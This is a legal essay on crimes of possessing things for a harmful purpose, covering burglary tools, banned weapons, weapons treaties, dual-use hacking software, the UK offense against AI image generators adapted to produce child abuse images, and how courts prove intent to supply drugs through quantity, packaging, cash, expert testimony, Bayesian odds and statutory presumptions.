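An altered object needs less supporting evidence of intent. The New York Appellate Term's *People v Thompson (Charlene)* (2017) concerned a bag lined with foil and tape to hide security tags from a shop's detectors. The judges held that having the lined bag in a shopping mall was enough to support the charge, though an ordinary bag would not have suggested criminal intent. The defendant had pleaded guilty, and the judges were deciding only whether the written accusation was adequate. A jury trial would have required stronger proof.

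In *State v. Warner* (1985), the Supreme Court of Oregon held that an object is adapted for burglary only if someone has modified it, for example by sharpening one end. Neither its capability nor its use in a burglary is enough. A man had broken into a barn by prying off the lock with a steel signpost seven and a half feet long, and being "armed with a burglar's tool" raised his maximum sentence from five years to 20. The state had argued that the signpost was adapted for burglary because it worked well as a pry bar. The court suggested that legislators may have seen altering a tool in advance as a sign of greater commitment to the crime.

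Massachusetts defines the tools more broadly than Oregon did. Its model jury instruction, *Possession of Burglarious Tools* (2009), accepts a screwdriver or kitchen knife that could reasonably be used to break in, provided that the accused intended to use it for that purpose and to commit a crime inside. An Oregon burglar faced the longer sentence for merely being armed with the tool, so Oregon needed a narrow definition of a tool to limit who received that sentence. Massachusetts can use a looser definition because the prosecution must also prove the accused's purpose.

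### Weapons banned outright

Section 5 of the *Firearms Act 1968* lists weapons that nobody in Britain may possess without written authority from the government, including machine guns, most handguns, rocket launchers, stun guns and devices that discharge a noxious liquid or gas. The prosecution does not have to prove a purpose, so a person who keeps a banned pistol as a souvenir commits the offense just as an armed robber does. A collector or dealer with a good reason must get authority beforehand, on conditions that ministers set, instead of explaining the reason to a jury afterwards.

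Courts apply the ban on prohibited weapons severely. In *Jenkins v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2020), a driver said that his passenger had produced a stun gun about ten minutes before police stopped the car. He had told her to "get that thing away from me", and she had put it in the glove compartment. The High Court held that even on that account he was in possession, because he knew it was there and chose to keep driving. The Court of Appeal had gone further in *R v Deyemi* (2007), holding that prosecutors do not need to prove that the holder knew, or could have known, that the thing was a prohibited weapon. Ashworth criticized this kind of offense as unfair to people who make honest mistakes.

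The law has come to require less proof of intent for some weapons. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Knife and Other Weapons Offences* describes a separate offense of possessing certain listed weapons even in private. Knuckledusters are on the list, so a man who keeps one in a drawer at home can now commit an offense even if he has no plan to use it, unless a specific defense applies. The maximum sentence is six months in prison, compared with four years for carrying an offensive weapon in public.

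### Types and quantities

A flat ban would not work for many biological and chemical materials, because researchers, factories and hospitals need them. Design is not a useful test for a bacterium either. The test under international treaties is whether the kind and amount of a material fit a peaceful use.

In Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, countries promise never to make, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, such as preventing disease and protecting people against attack. The treaty has 189 member states, according to the *Biological Weapons Convention* page of the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA).

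Botulinum toxin is one of the most poisonous substances known and also the active ingredient in Botox. A government laboratory that studies treatments can justify holding a tiny amount. No medical use could explain kilograms of it, so a country that kept that much would be in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention even if nobody found a document that mentioned weapons.

The Chemical Weapons Convention states the rule slightly differently. Under Article II(1)(a), toxic chemicals are weapons unless the holder intends them for permitted purposes, and then only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A city waterworks can keep tanks of chlorine, although armies used chlorine as a weapon in the First World War. If the waterworks planned to release the gas on a neighboring town, the same chlorine would be a chemical weapon. It would also be one if the waterworks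 held far more than any peaceful use required, even if its plans were peaceful.

Both treaties are stricter about equipment. Shells and other devices specifically designed to spread these poisons count as weapons, whatever the owner says they are for. The Chemical Weapons Convention also limits each country to a total of one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals, such as sarin, for permitted purposes.

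These treaties bind governments, which then have to write criminal laws for individuals. In the United States, 18 U.S.C. 175 has two tiers. Subsection (a) covers having a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon", and carries up to life in prison. Subsection (b) covers knowingly possessing one whose type or quantity is not reasonably justified by a peaceful purpose in the circumstances. It carries a lower maximum of ten years, but prosecutors do not have to prove that the holder wanted a weapon.

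Congress added the lower tier, subsection (b), in 2001. Six years earlier, Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with links to white supremacist groups, had ordered vials of plague bacteria by mail from a commercial culture collection. Possessing the bacteria was not a crime then, and Harris pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Under subsection (b) today, prosecutors could ask what peaceful purpose justified a private person keeping plague bacteria, without having to show what he planned to do with them.

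A rule based on quantity works better for chemicals than for living organisms, because a person with a small sample of bacteria can grow more, which isn't possible with a chemical such as chlorine. For pathogens, the type of organism and the holder's circumstances therefore matter more than the amount.

### Software with two uses

The quantity of software someone holds does not help prove intent, since a single copy of a program can be enough to attack thousands of computers. The nature of the program is not always a good guide to intent either. A company may hire specialists to test whether criminals can break into its network, and those specialists need the same tools as the criminals.

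The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, known as the Budapest Convention, opened for signature in 2001. Its drafters rejected covering only programs designed exclusively for crime because they expected this to be almost impossible to prove. They also rejected covering every program that criminals might use. Article 6 covers programs designed or adapted "primarily" for computer crime, and it requires that a person who possesses one intend that someone use it for such a crime. It does not require countries to punish people who hold these tools for authorized testing. National laws differ in how far they follow Article 6.

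| Law | Programs covered | Conduct covered | Purpose required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, art 6 | Designed or adapted primarily for computer crime | Possessing, making, selling and distributing | Use in a computer crime |
| Computer Misuse Act 1990, s 3A (UK) | Any program or data | Making, adapting, supplying and obtaining | Use in a computer crime; for suppliers, believing such use is likely can be enough |
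| German Criminal Code, s 202c | Programs whose purpose is illegal access to data or its interception | Making, obtaining and distributing | Preparing such an offense |

Section 3A has no test based on the program's design, so liability depends on what the person intends or believes. A security tester who downloads a password cracker to check a client's system commits no offense, but someone who downloads the same file to read an ex-partner's email does. The section does not punish possession by itself, so a person who obtained a tool innocently and later decided to misuse it commits no offense, at least until they try to do so or pass the tool on.

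Germany's section 202c, added in 2007, alarmed security professionals because many of their tools can be used for illegal access. The head of a security company, a university teacher and a private computer user complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. In May 2009 the court dismissed their complaints as inadmissible, but its reasoning largely gave them what they wanted. It held that the law covers a program only if someone developed or modified it with the intention of committing the listed crimes, and if that intention shows objectively, for instance in the program's design or marketing. Being especially suitable for crime is not enough. The judges added that a tester who obtains real malware to check a system with its owner's consent is not preparing an offense.

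The court's reading resembles the Oregon decision about the signpost, but the German law still requires a criminal purpose when a program qualifies. A tool built purely for attack is therefore treated more leniently than a knuckleduster. A practical reason is that security staff often learn most from testing their systems against real attack tools, whereas protecting a shop doesn't require a knuckleduster.

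### Programs made to create abuse images

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* takes the opposite approach for one kind of program. It adds section 46A to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which bans making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child sexual abuse images. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service. The maximum sentence is five years.

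Prosecutors do not have to prove that the possessor planned to create any child sexual abuse images. Making or possessing such images was already a crime, so a program built to produce them has no ordinary lawful use. According to a Home Office factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders further train existing image models on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images, found one web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. The harmful purpose comes from whoever trained the model to produce abuse images, so a later holder can commit the offense without having one.

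The Act does protect some holders, who generally have to prove their defense:

- a person who received the generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time;
- a person who did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was;
- people acting to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings;
- members of the intelligence services, and staff of the media regulator Ofcom, doing their official work.

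Internet providers that only carry or temporarily store users' files do not commit the offense, and hosts must remove a generator promptly once they know about it. The Act also lets ministers authorize organizations to possess generators for testing. Section 72 is more lenient than the firearms ban because it gives a defense to people who did not know what they had, while a similar mistake is no defense under the firearms ban. The section 72 defense does not cover people who make or adapt a generator, probably because making something "for use" in creating the images already implies a purpose.

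A general image model is not a prohibited generator merely because someone could use it to make abuse images. The offense covers generators "made or adapted" for that purpose, and according to the factsheet it "will not criminalise AI developers". The factsheet cannot bind a court, but the Oregon and German decisions support the same reading, since both courts refused to treat a capability as a purpose. If someone trains the general model further to make abuse images, the altered copy is prohibited no matter who possesses it. By the reasoning in *Vasili*, it would be prohibited even if it could still draw landscapes.

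The hard cases will be about side effects. Suppose a developer trains a model to make legal pornography of adults and it also becomes much better at producing illegal images. The developer has altered the model, but not for that purpose. As with the accidentally broken milk bottle, the question is whether the alterer's intention matters, which English courts have not settled.

Parliament was more cautious about criminalizing programs that make fake nude images of adults. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers making, adapting or supplying such a program, but not possessing one. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the accused made or supplied it to generate such images. Developers have a defense if they prove they took all reasonable steps to prevent the creation of images without the subject's consent. The maximum sentence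 is three years. The lighter treatment fits because these programs can have lawful uses, since adults, unlike children, can consent to such images.

Section 99 has been in force since 29 June 2026. Section 72, like the new knife offense, was not in force in late July, though ministers may have brought it into force since.

Section 72 also omits the third part of the 1953 definition, which covers things that are neither made nor adapted for harm but that the holder intends to use harmfully. A man who installs an ordinary image model and plans to make abuse images with it therefore does not yet possess a prohibited generator. Police could charge him under older laws if he made an image or tried to.

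## Proving purpose from circumstances

A bag of cocaine looks the same whether its holder plans to sell it or use it. Possessing it is a crime either way, but intent to supply can add years to the sentence, so many defendants admit possession and dispute only their purpose. Drug cases therefore provide the fullest record of how prosecutors prove purpose.

Direct proof of purpose is rare. *Drug Offences*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, gives two examples of it, an admission and testimony from a witness such as an officer who watched the suspect. But a dealer has good reason not to confess, and the supply has not happened yet, so no buyer can testify about it. Prosecutors therefore usually rely on circumstantial evidence, meaning facts from which jurors can infer another fact.

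The inference has to be a strong one. In *Regina v Jabber* (2006), Lord Justice Moses explained that jurors who infer guilt from a combination of circumstances must reject every realistic possibility consistent with innocence. A judge deciding whether to let the case go to the jury asks only whether a reasonable jury could do that, even if another reasonable jury would not. Virginia's formula, which the state's Court of Appeals applied in *Wells v. Commonwealth* (1986), is that the circumstances must "exclude every reasonable hypothesis of innocence". In both places, most of the argument is about whether the accused has a believable innocent story. ("Innocent" here means only that the person did not intend to supply.)

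### The clues in drug cases

The most obvious clue is quantity. Someone who has far more of a drug than one person would take probably means to pass some of it on. But the amount means little until a court knows how quickly the holder uses the drug. In *Regina v Taswir Mohammed* (2013), a Court of Appeal case, police had found ten small bags of cannabis weighing 13.24 grams in total. Mohammed told them he smoked about half an ounce (14 grams) a month, so by his account the bags held roughly four weeks' supply.

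Users can have good reasons to buy in bulk. The Sentencing Council once dropped a plan to grade possession offenses by quantity, partly because some users buy a lot at once to limit their contact with criminals, and because dependent users need more. By contrast, a police expert in a heroin case before the Court of Appeals of Virginia testified that users do not buy a large supply at once because they would lose all of it if police caught them, though he conceded that an extreme user might have that much. In another Virginia appeal, a man who called himself a cocaine addict said that he smoked up to 70 ten-dollar packets a day and paid less by buying in bulk. The jury did not believe that the drug was only for him, and the judges found enough evidence to support its verdict. Yet the Virginia courts reversed the conviction of Burke, who had $700 worth of cocaine, because the officer had not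 testified that this was too much for personal use over a period of time. Some legislatures avoid these disputes by letting courts presume an intention to supply from quantity alone, which raises separate questions of fairness.

The Crown Prosecution Service also lists unusual purity, which suggests that the holder is close to the importer, and a variety of drugs, which may suggest that they are selling them. Variety is weak evidence because many people take more than one drug.

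Packaging may show that the accused planned to pass the drug on, or only that someone had passed it on to them. A dealer who sells single doses has to divide the drug beforehand, so a bag of identical wraps looks like stock, but a customer who buys ten wraps also has ten identical wraps. In *Monroe v. Commonwealth*, another Virginia case, the court required additional evidence to rule out that the accused had bought the drug already packaged. A user may also divide up a bulk purchase to ration it, as Mohammed said he had done. Unused bags are stronger evidence than full ones, because a customer doesn't need a supply of them. In the Court of Appeal case *Regina v Anthony Hayes* (2010), police had found freezer bags in the kitchen, which most households have, and self-sealing bags about an inch square, stored with digital scales. An officer testified that dealers typically sell cocaine in bags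 like the small ones.

Dealers use scales to measure out what they sell, and buyers may use them to check that they got what they paid for. The dissenting judge in the Virginia case *Barksdale v. Commonwealth* would have reversed a conviction because the accused gave that explanation and police had found no packaging or cutting agents (powders that dealers mix into a drug to add bulk) to contradict it. Under the prosecutors' guidance, scales and bags that could belong in any kitchen carry weight only if their presence is not consistent with ordinary domestic use.

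Drug buyers usually pay in cash, so a large sum of cash is a sign of dealing. But honest people and people who commit other crimes also keep cash. Mohammed said £17,160 came from the sale of his brother's car, and Hayes said some of his money came from gambling.

Messages come closest to direct proof, since they can contain the holder's own account of his plans. But dealers rarely write plainly, and their slang has to be interpreted. In *Sandhu v R* (2012), a Court of Appeal case, police stopped a student and found 378 grams of powder containing cocaine under his car seat and a text about "bagging up" on his phone. He told the jury that he hadn't known about the cocaine, and that "bagging" and "cutting" referred to bagging rubble and cutting holes for a fence. The friend he had been texting confirmed the story. The jury convicted him, but it also had other evidence, including three urgent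 texts that arrived just after his arrest, one saying that somebody was waiting. If the texts about bagging and cutting had been the only evidence, his explanation might have been enough for an acquittal.

The absence of equipment for taking the drug can also suggest supply. A heroin user normally has needles or foil, and a cannabis smoker has papers or a grinder, so someone who has the drug but nothing to take it with may be holding it for others. The strength of this evidence depends on where police looked. In *Dukes v. Commonwealth* (1984), police had found cannabis but no equipment at a woman's workplace, and Virginia's Supreme Court thought it more likely that she used the drug somewhere else. She also did not have to prove that she was a user, because the small quantity already suggested it. When police do find equipment, it can suggest personal use. They had found a grinder in the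 flat in Mohammed's case, and the prosecution's expert agreed that grinders are associated with users.

### What police experts add

Most jurors do not know how much heroin an addict takes in a day or how dealers wrap it, so prosecutors call experienced officers to explain. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument by Mohammed's lawyers that jurors could judge the habits of cannabis users for themselves. It held that the expert's knowledge of how users and dealers operate was outside ordinary experience.

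These experts have seen many cases, but not a random sample of drug users. In one Virginia case that was appealed, an officer testified that he had never arrested a "mere user" carrying 17 packets of heroin. That would be good evidence if officers established who was a mere user before counting the packets. But if they classify people partly by the number of packets, they will record someone with 17 as a dealer, and the officer will never meet a user with 17, however many there are. The expert against Mohammed similarly said that he had never met a user who divided cannabis into several bags. The defense lawyer replied that a person going out for the evening might want to take only one bag.

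An estimate of how common the same facts are among users helps a jury most, because dealers' habits are seldom in dispute. A concession about how common those facts are among users can decide a case, as it did in *Wells*.

### Four seizures and four results

In 1967 federal agents stopped a car in Weehawken, New Jersey, soon after it came out of the tunnel from Manhattan. Turner, one of the men in the car, threw a foil package onto a nearby wall. It held 14.68 grams of powder, which was 5% cocaine (less than a gram) and the rest sugar. Under the front seat was a package of 275 small glassine bags of heroin mixture, in 11 bundles of 25. For each drug, the government charged him with handling it while knowing that it had been smuggled into the country, and with buying, dispensing or distributing it outside a package bearing federal tax stamps. A jury convicted him on all four counts. Although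 he was not charged with possession with intent, the courts had to decide for the tax-stamp offense whether the packages showed that he was distributing drugs.

In *Turner v. United States* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Turner's heroin convictions and reversed his cocaine ones. Justice White thought the 275 bags of heroin were enough by themselves to prove distribution, because someone had packed the drug "to supply individual demands". Bare possession of heroin, he added, would have fallen far short. At the reported price of about $5 each, the bags were worth some $1,375. The cocaine was in a single small package that Turner might have kept to use himself.

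In *Turner*, the Court found that Turner dealt in heroin but refused to infer that he was also distributing cocaine, even though he had thrown his cocaine away when he saw he was about to be caught. It reasoned that a heroin dealer can have another drug for personal use. The intent to distribute must therefore concern the drug named in the charge.

The Court also upheld the heroin smuggling count and reversed the cocaine one, but for a different reason. The prosecution had offered no evidence of where either drug came from and relied on a statute that let jurors infer smuggling from possession. That inference was sound for heroin, because practically all heroin in the United States was smuggled and Turner must have known his was too. But American companies lawfully made 609 kilograms of cocaine in 1966, far more than smugglers brought in, and thieves stole enough of it that Turner's might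 have been domestic. The decision removed one of his two consecutive ten-year sentences. Justices Black and Douglas dissented, arguing that inferences of this kind relieve the government of its duty to prove its case.

Ruth Ellen Wells had fewer packages than Turner and a much more plausible innocent explanation. In 1984 police in Roanoke, Virginia, searched a friend's apartment while Wells was visiting, and she told an officer that whatever they found in the back was hers. They found 70 knotted-off corners of plastic bags, each containing cannabis, packed ten to a sandwich bag. The cannabis weighed 4.2 ounces and was worth $700. Police found no unusual amount of cash and no drug equipment. A jury convicted her of possession with intent to distribute and fixed her sentence at five months in jail and a $1,000 fine.

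The prosecution's witnesses weakened its case against Wells. Her friend said nothing about any dealing in the apartment. The police witness agreed that the packaging was as consistent with buying as with selling. He called the quantity unusual for personal use but did not say it was totally inconsistent with personal use over time. At one corner a day, 70 would last ten weeks. The Court of Appeals of Virginia reversed her conviction and allowed prosecutors to retry her only for simple possession.

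The prosecutors in *Wells* had relied on an earlier Virginia case, *Colbert v. Commonwealth* (1978), which involved a much smaller amount. After a rock concert, Colbert had five "nickel bags" of cannabis, a large plastic bag with residue in it, and more than $200 in small bills stuffed loosely into his pocket. The state's Supreme Court upheld his conviction for possessing the cannabis with intent to distribute it. Jurors could conclude that he had divided up the contents of the large bag, sold most of the smaller bags at the concert and kept the rest to sell. Those sales would account for both the cash and the small amount left. *Wells* and *Colbert* together show that a large quantity with no other evidence of dealing can be weaker proof of intent than a small quantity found with such evidence.

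English judges left more to the jury in the Court of Appeal's *Rex v Amrik Singh Bachra* (2022). Bachra had parked his car in a country lane and run from the police. Officers found nine cling-film wraps inside the driver's door, holding 2.6 grams of heroin in total. They also found more heroin, small amounts of cocaine and cannabis, re-sealable bags and three phones. Only one message on the phones possibly supported dealing in Class A drugs, which include heroin and cocaine. Bachra did not testify, but his lawyer argued that the drugs were for Bachra's own use. The prosecution's expert, Bryn Lewis, said that he would expect somebody buying in bulk for personal use to have one packet, and that separate units were for street dealing. The jury convicted Bachra, and the judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison.

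Bachra's lawyer then produced statements that two officers from the same police force had made in unrelated cases in 2017. He argued that the statements proved Lewis wrong and that nobody could infer supply from several single units of a drug. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal, saying that the defense could have found this evidence before the trial and called its own expert. The judges added that the question was whether personal use was a possible explanation on these facts, not how bulk buyers generally behave.

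That ruling is defensible as procedure, since defendants could otherwise prolong cases by saving their experts for the appeal, but it leaves doubts about the evidence. If experienced officers in one force disagree about whether users buy ready-made wraps in quantity, the wraps are weaker evidence than Lewis's testimony suggested, and no court has decided which officers were right. Nine wraps are also far fewer than Turner's 275 bags, and Virginia judges required more than that from the prosecution in *Wells*. The remaining evidence, mainly three phones and a mixture of drugs, would not have been strong on its own.

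### Adding the clues together

Each clue could have an innocent explanation, so much depends on how the clues combine. Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives a way to combine them and is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 4 that a person intends to supply mean that one in five such people intends to supply.

Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it turns up among people who intend to supply than among people who do not. If 60% of suppliers and 20% of users keep their drugs in separate wraps, the likelihood ratio for wraps is 3. Multiplying the odds of intent to supply by this ratio gives the new odds. The figures in this example are illustrative, and real values would vary with the drug, place and year.

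Suppose police find a man with a moderately large amount of cocaine in separate wraps, a set of scales and nothing to take the drug with. Suppose also that the odds that he intends to supply it are 1 to 4 before considering this evidence.

| Evidence added | Likelihood ratio | Odds of supply | Probability of supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Quantity | 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
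| Separate wraps | 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Scales | 2 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| No equipment for use | 2 | 12 to 1 | 92% |

No clue has a ratio above 4, yet together they turn an unlikely conclusion into a probable one.

The calculation is correct only if each ratio allows for the evidence already counted. Wraps and scales tend to go together, for users as well as dealers, because a user who divides his cocaine to ration it needs scales. If practically everyone who makes wraps owns scales, police who have already found the wraps learn almost nothing new from finding the scales. The two items are then a single clue worth 3, and the odds come to 6 to 1, or about 86%. The chance that the man does not intend to supply is about one in seven, rather than one in thirteen, on the same evidence. A prosecutor who lists the wraps, scales, bags and cling film as four separate signs may be counting one activity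 four times.

The absence of an expected clue also matters. If police find large sums of cash on 60% of suppliers and 20% of users, they find none on 40% of suppliers and 80% of users. Finding no cash therefore has a likelihood ratio of one half and lowers odds of 12 to 1 to 6 to 1. In *Wells* there was no cash or dealing equipment, and the court rightly counted that in her favor.

The starting odds matter most and are the hardest to justify. If the man had come to police attention in a way that made supply less likely, with starting odds of 1 to 20, the same four clues would give odds of only 2.4 to 1, or a probability of about 71%. Trials have no agreed way to set the starting odds, and the presumption of innocence arguably forbids basing them on how often the police arrest dealers.

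Courts do not ask jurors to do this arithmetic. In *R v Adams* (1996), a rape case with DNA evidence, the English Court of Appeal disapproved of teaching juries Bayes' theorem because it would draw them into needless complexity. The criminal standard of proof has no agreed percentage, but few people would say they were sure of a conclusion that is wrong one time in seven. The arithmetic is most useful for checking an argument, because anyone who relies on a clue then has to estimate how often it appears among people without the purpose and consider whether it repeats something already counted.

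### Cash and past dealing

Some evidence suggests that the accused is or was a dealer without indicating what he planned to do with the drugs in the charge. Cash is the standard example, because a person cannot have earned it from drugs he still has. As with the offense of going equipped, the intention must concern the future. The prosecutors' guidance recommends a charge of supplying if the evidence relates to the past.

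In *R v Batt* (1994), the English Court of Appeal held that the prosecution should not have used evidence of money against a person accused of possessing cannabis with intent to supply it. A year later, in *R v Steven Grant* (1995), the court held instead that the trial judge's mistake was not telling the jurors how to approach money found on the defendant, though it upheld the conviction.

Under the direction that developed from *Grant*, jurors must first be sure that the accused's innocent explanation for the cash is untrue. They must then be sure that the cash shows he was still dealing when police found the drugs, not just that he had dealt in the past. Only then can they use it as evidence of his intent.

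Hayes's case shows how the steps work when the accused admits to some dealing. He had £1,100 in £50 notes on him and at least another £1,500 in a jacket upstairs. He admitted possessing cocaine but said it was for his own use, and that the money came from gambling and selling cannabis. There was evidence that he had been in a casino the night before. By his own account, he made only £200 to £300 a fortnight from cannabis and spent at least £600 a week on cocaine. The jurors could reasonably decide that these figures did not support his explanation. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction because the judge had made clear that the jurors must consider whether cannabis sales could explain the money.

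The distinction broke down in Mohammed's case. Police had found a list of names and figures with his fingerprints on it, and the names resembled contacts in his phones. Some entries had much larger figures and an "H" beside them, which the prosecution's expert took to mean heroin. The £17,160 was found at his brother's house two months after his arrest. Prosecutors accepted that small-scale cannabis dealing could not account for so much money, so they told the jury that it came partly from heroin, although he faced no heroin charge. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, despite strong evidence on the cannabis, because the jury might have thought he dealt heroin and convicted him of the nearest available offense. It did not order a retrial because he had already served his sentence.

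Australia's highest court, the High Court, is more willing to treat cash as evidence of intent to sell. In *The Queen v Falzon* (2018), police had found 120,800 Australian dollars hidden around Falzon's home, and he or his associates were growing cannabis at other properties. An appeal court in the state of Victoria had thrown out his convictions, reasoning that money from past sales could not show why he possessed particular plants on one day in December 2013. The High Court restored the convictions because money from earlier sales made it more likely that he was running a continuing business, and someone in the business of selling cannabis probably means to sell what he has.

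The Australian reasoning is sound when the other evidence shows an operating business, as it did for Falzon, whose associates' properties contained 92 plants, scales and a bag-sealing machine. It would be weaker for someone with a few grams and some old savings. The English direction makes this difference explicit by requiring jurors to decide whether the dealing was still going on.

Cash may also be relevant to whether the accused possessed the drugs at all. A law report in *The Independent* covers Diane Morris's successful appeal against her conviction. Police said they had found 17.74 grams of heroin in her bra and £5,000 in a carrier bag, and she said they had invented both. If she did have the heroin, the money helps to show what it was for, but it could help prove that she had it only by suggesting that she was a dealer and therefore the sort of person who carries heroin. In *R v Elroy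 Everton Edwards* (1997), the Court of Appeal held that cash, equipment and lifestyle were relevant to intent but not to possession, but suggested that judges should reconsider such an absolute rule.

### Earlier crimes

American federal courts approach the same problem through Rule 404(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The rule forbids using a person's other crimes or wrongs to show that he has a certain character and acted in keeping with it on the occasion in question. It permits such evidence for other purposes, including proving intent and knowledge. Prosecutors in drug cases have therefore often presented an old drug conviction as proof of intent.

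An old conviction usually proves present intent only by way of character. The reasoning is that a man sold cocaine five years ago, so he is a person who sells cocaine, so he meant to sell the cocaine he has now. The middle step is an inference about his character, even if the conclusion is called "intent". But if he sold cocaine yesterday to a customer who has arranged to come back today, yesterday's sale is part of a plan that includes the drugs he has now, and jurors can infer his intent without considering his character.

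The federal appeals court in Philadelphia applied this strictly in *United States v. Davis* (2013). Police had found nearly a kilogram of cocaine in a vehicle Davis was sitting in, and he said he had not known it was there. The trial judge let the jury hear about his two earlier convictions for possessing cocaine. The appeals court ordered a new trial. A possession conviction is weak evidence of intent to distribute, because selling a drug also takes money, contacts and a willingness to trade. The convictions also did not show that Davis would have recognized the cocaine in the vehicle, because the government had not shown that it resembled what he had possessed before.

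In *United States v. Gomez* (2014), the federal appeals court in Chicago set a more general test. Agents had recorded a drug customer talking on the phone to a supplier who used a nickname. Prosecutors said the supplier was Gomez, while the defense said it was his brother-in-law, who lived in the same house. To identify Gomez as the voice, prosecutors told the jury that agents had found a small amount of cocaine in his bedroom weeks after the calls. The full court held that prosecutors must explain how such evidence supports a permitted purpose, such as identity or intent, without relying on the person's tendency to commit crimes. Naming the purpose is not enough. The bedroom cocaine failed that test because it made Gomez more likely to be the supplier only if people who have some cocaine tend to deal it. The court still upheld his conviction because the other evidence was strong enough to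 make the error harmless.

The rule excludes a person's record even though it can be informative. In *Michelson v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court explained that such evidence tends to weigh too much with jurors, who may prejudge a person with a bad record. In the worked example, a previous conviction for dealing would raise the starting odds, perhaps considerably. But jurors may raise the odds too much, or may stop caring about proof once they have decided that the accused deserves prison. The rule also protects people who have given up crime, whose records would mislead jurors.

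English law is now more permissive. Under the Criminal Justice Act 2003, judges can admit evidence that a defendant tends to commit crimes of the kind charged, unless it would make the trial unfair. The heroin entries in Mohammed's list might have been admissible on that basis, but nobody at the trial asked to admit them that way, so the judge never considered whether doing so would be unfair.

### What most people in the same position know

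Evidence about other people raises a related problem. In August 2020, Delilah Diaz drove from Mexico to a US border post. An officer tried to roll down one of her car windows and heard a crunch in the door. The car contained 56 packages of methamphetamine, just over 54 pounds in total, worth an estimated $368,550. Diaz said that the car belonged to her boyfriend and that she had no idea about the drugs. To convict her of importing them, prosecutors had to prove that she knew about them. They did not have to prove a further purpose, but juries infer knowledge and purpose from the same kinds of circumstances.

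The dispute in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Diaz v. United States* (2024) was about the testimony of the government's expert, Andrew Flood, a Homeland Security agent who had not worked on the Diaz investigation. He testified that in most cases the driver knows about the drugs, because a gang that used an unwitting courier could not be sure where its drugs would end up or how to get them back. On cross-examination he agreed that gangs sometimes use unwitting couriers. The jury convicted Diaz, and the judge sentenced her to seven years in prison.

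Rule 704(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence forbids an expert in a criminal trial from giving an opinion on whether the accused had a mental state that the crime requires. Congress added it after the trial of John Hinckley, who shot President Reagan, because psychiatrists there had contradicted one another about his sanity. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that Flood had not broken the rule. Justice Thomas reasoned that an opinion about most couriers is not an opinion about Diaz. If Flood had said that all couriers know they are carrying drugs, he would have been describing her too. Since he said "most", the jury still had to decide whether she was an exception. Justice Jackson agreed and pointed out that the accused can use the same kind of evidence. An expert may explain, for example, what people with a certain mental illness generally understand about their actions.

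Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, argued in his *Diaz* dissent that the majority had let prosecutors evade the rule. Everyone agreed that Flood could not have told the jury that Diaz "most likely knew". Gorsuch reasoned that telling the jury that most people in her position know they are carrying drugs conveys the same message in two steps, and that the rule covers any opinion "about" the mental state, whether certain or only probable. He also asked what would happen when an expert testified that 99% of couriers know.

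He also questions how anyone could learn what couriers know. Government experts used to testify that all couriers knew they were carrying drugs, until evidence of unwitting couriers forced them to say "most" instead. Nobody knows how many people went to prison partly because of the earlier claim. The evidence may also be circular. When an agent's testimony helps convict a courier who claimed ignorance, agents can cite that conviction in the next trial as another case of a courier who knew. The prosecution also did not need Flood's testimony. It could point out that Diaz had seen her supposed boyfriend two or three times at most, did not know his phone number or address, and would not name the friend who had given her a second phone found in the car.

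Before her sentencing, Diaz admitted that she had made up the boyfriend and had smuggled drugs in the past. The jury was right, but that doesn't show Flood's evidence was reliable, because the holes in her story would have supported the same verdict without his testimony.

The majority has the better argument on one point, which is that a statistic about a group is legitimate information about its members. The starting odds in the worked example are such a statistic. The value of such a statistic depends on how it was obtained, and Flood relied on experience rather than a count. Even a good statistic is only a starting point, as it would be for someone judging an AI model by how most similar models had behaved in tests. If nine couriers in ten know what they are carrying, a jury that convicted every courier on that basis alone would convict every unwitting one. To distinguish Diaz from the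 unwitting couriers, jurors needed facts about her, such as her answers about the boyfriend and the phone.

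## Laws that presume purpose from possession or quantity

The jurors in *Diaz* had to decide what the driver knew. Legislatures sometimes make part of that decision in advance by enacting a presumption, a rule that allows or requires a court to treat one fact as proved once the prosecution has proved another. In drug cases, the proved fact is usually possession of the drug, or of more than a set amount, and the presumed fact is intent to supply it. The more the accused must do to rebut the presumption, the closer the offense comes to a plain ban on possession.

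### Inferences, presumptions and reverse burdens

Suppose police find a man with five grams of heroin, and the only dispute is whether he meant to sell it. The mildest kind of rule allows jurors to infer from the quantity that he meant to sell, but does not require them to, and they must still be sure of it. The Theft Act's rule about articles made for burglary works this way.

A rebuttable presumption requires jurors to find that the accused meant to sell unless he rebuts it. The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Oakes* (1986) lists three ways a law can let him do so. He may only have to raise a reasonable doubt, or to produce enough evidence to put the presumed fact in question, such as testimony that he injects a gram a day. The prosecution must then prove his intent in the ordinary way. The harshest version, a reverse burden, requires him to prove that he did not mean to sell on the balance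 of probabilities (more likely than not).

The rules produce different verdicts when the evidence is mixed. Each percentage in the table below is the jurors' estimate, after hearing both sides, of the chance that the man meant to sell.

| Rule | He offers no evidence | 60% likely that he meant to sell | 30% likely that he meant to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted inference | Jurors decide | Not guilty | Not guilty |
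| Presumption he can rebut by raising a doubt | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Reverse burden | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty |
| Ban on possession | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |

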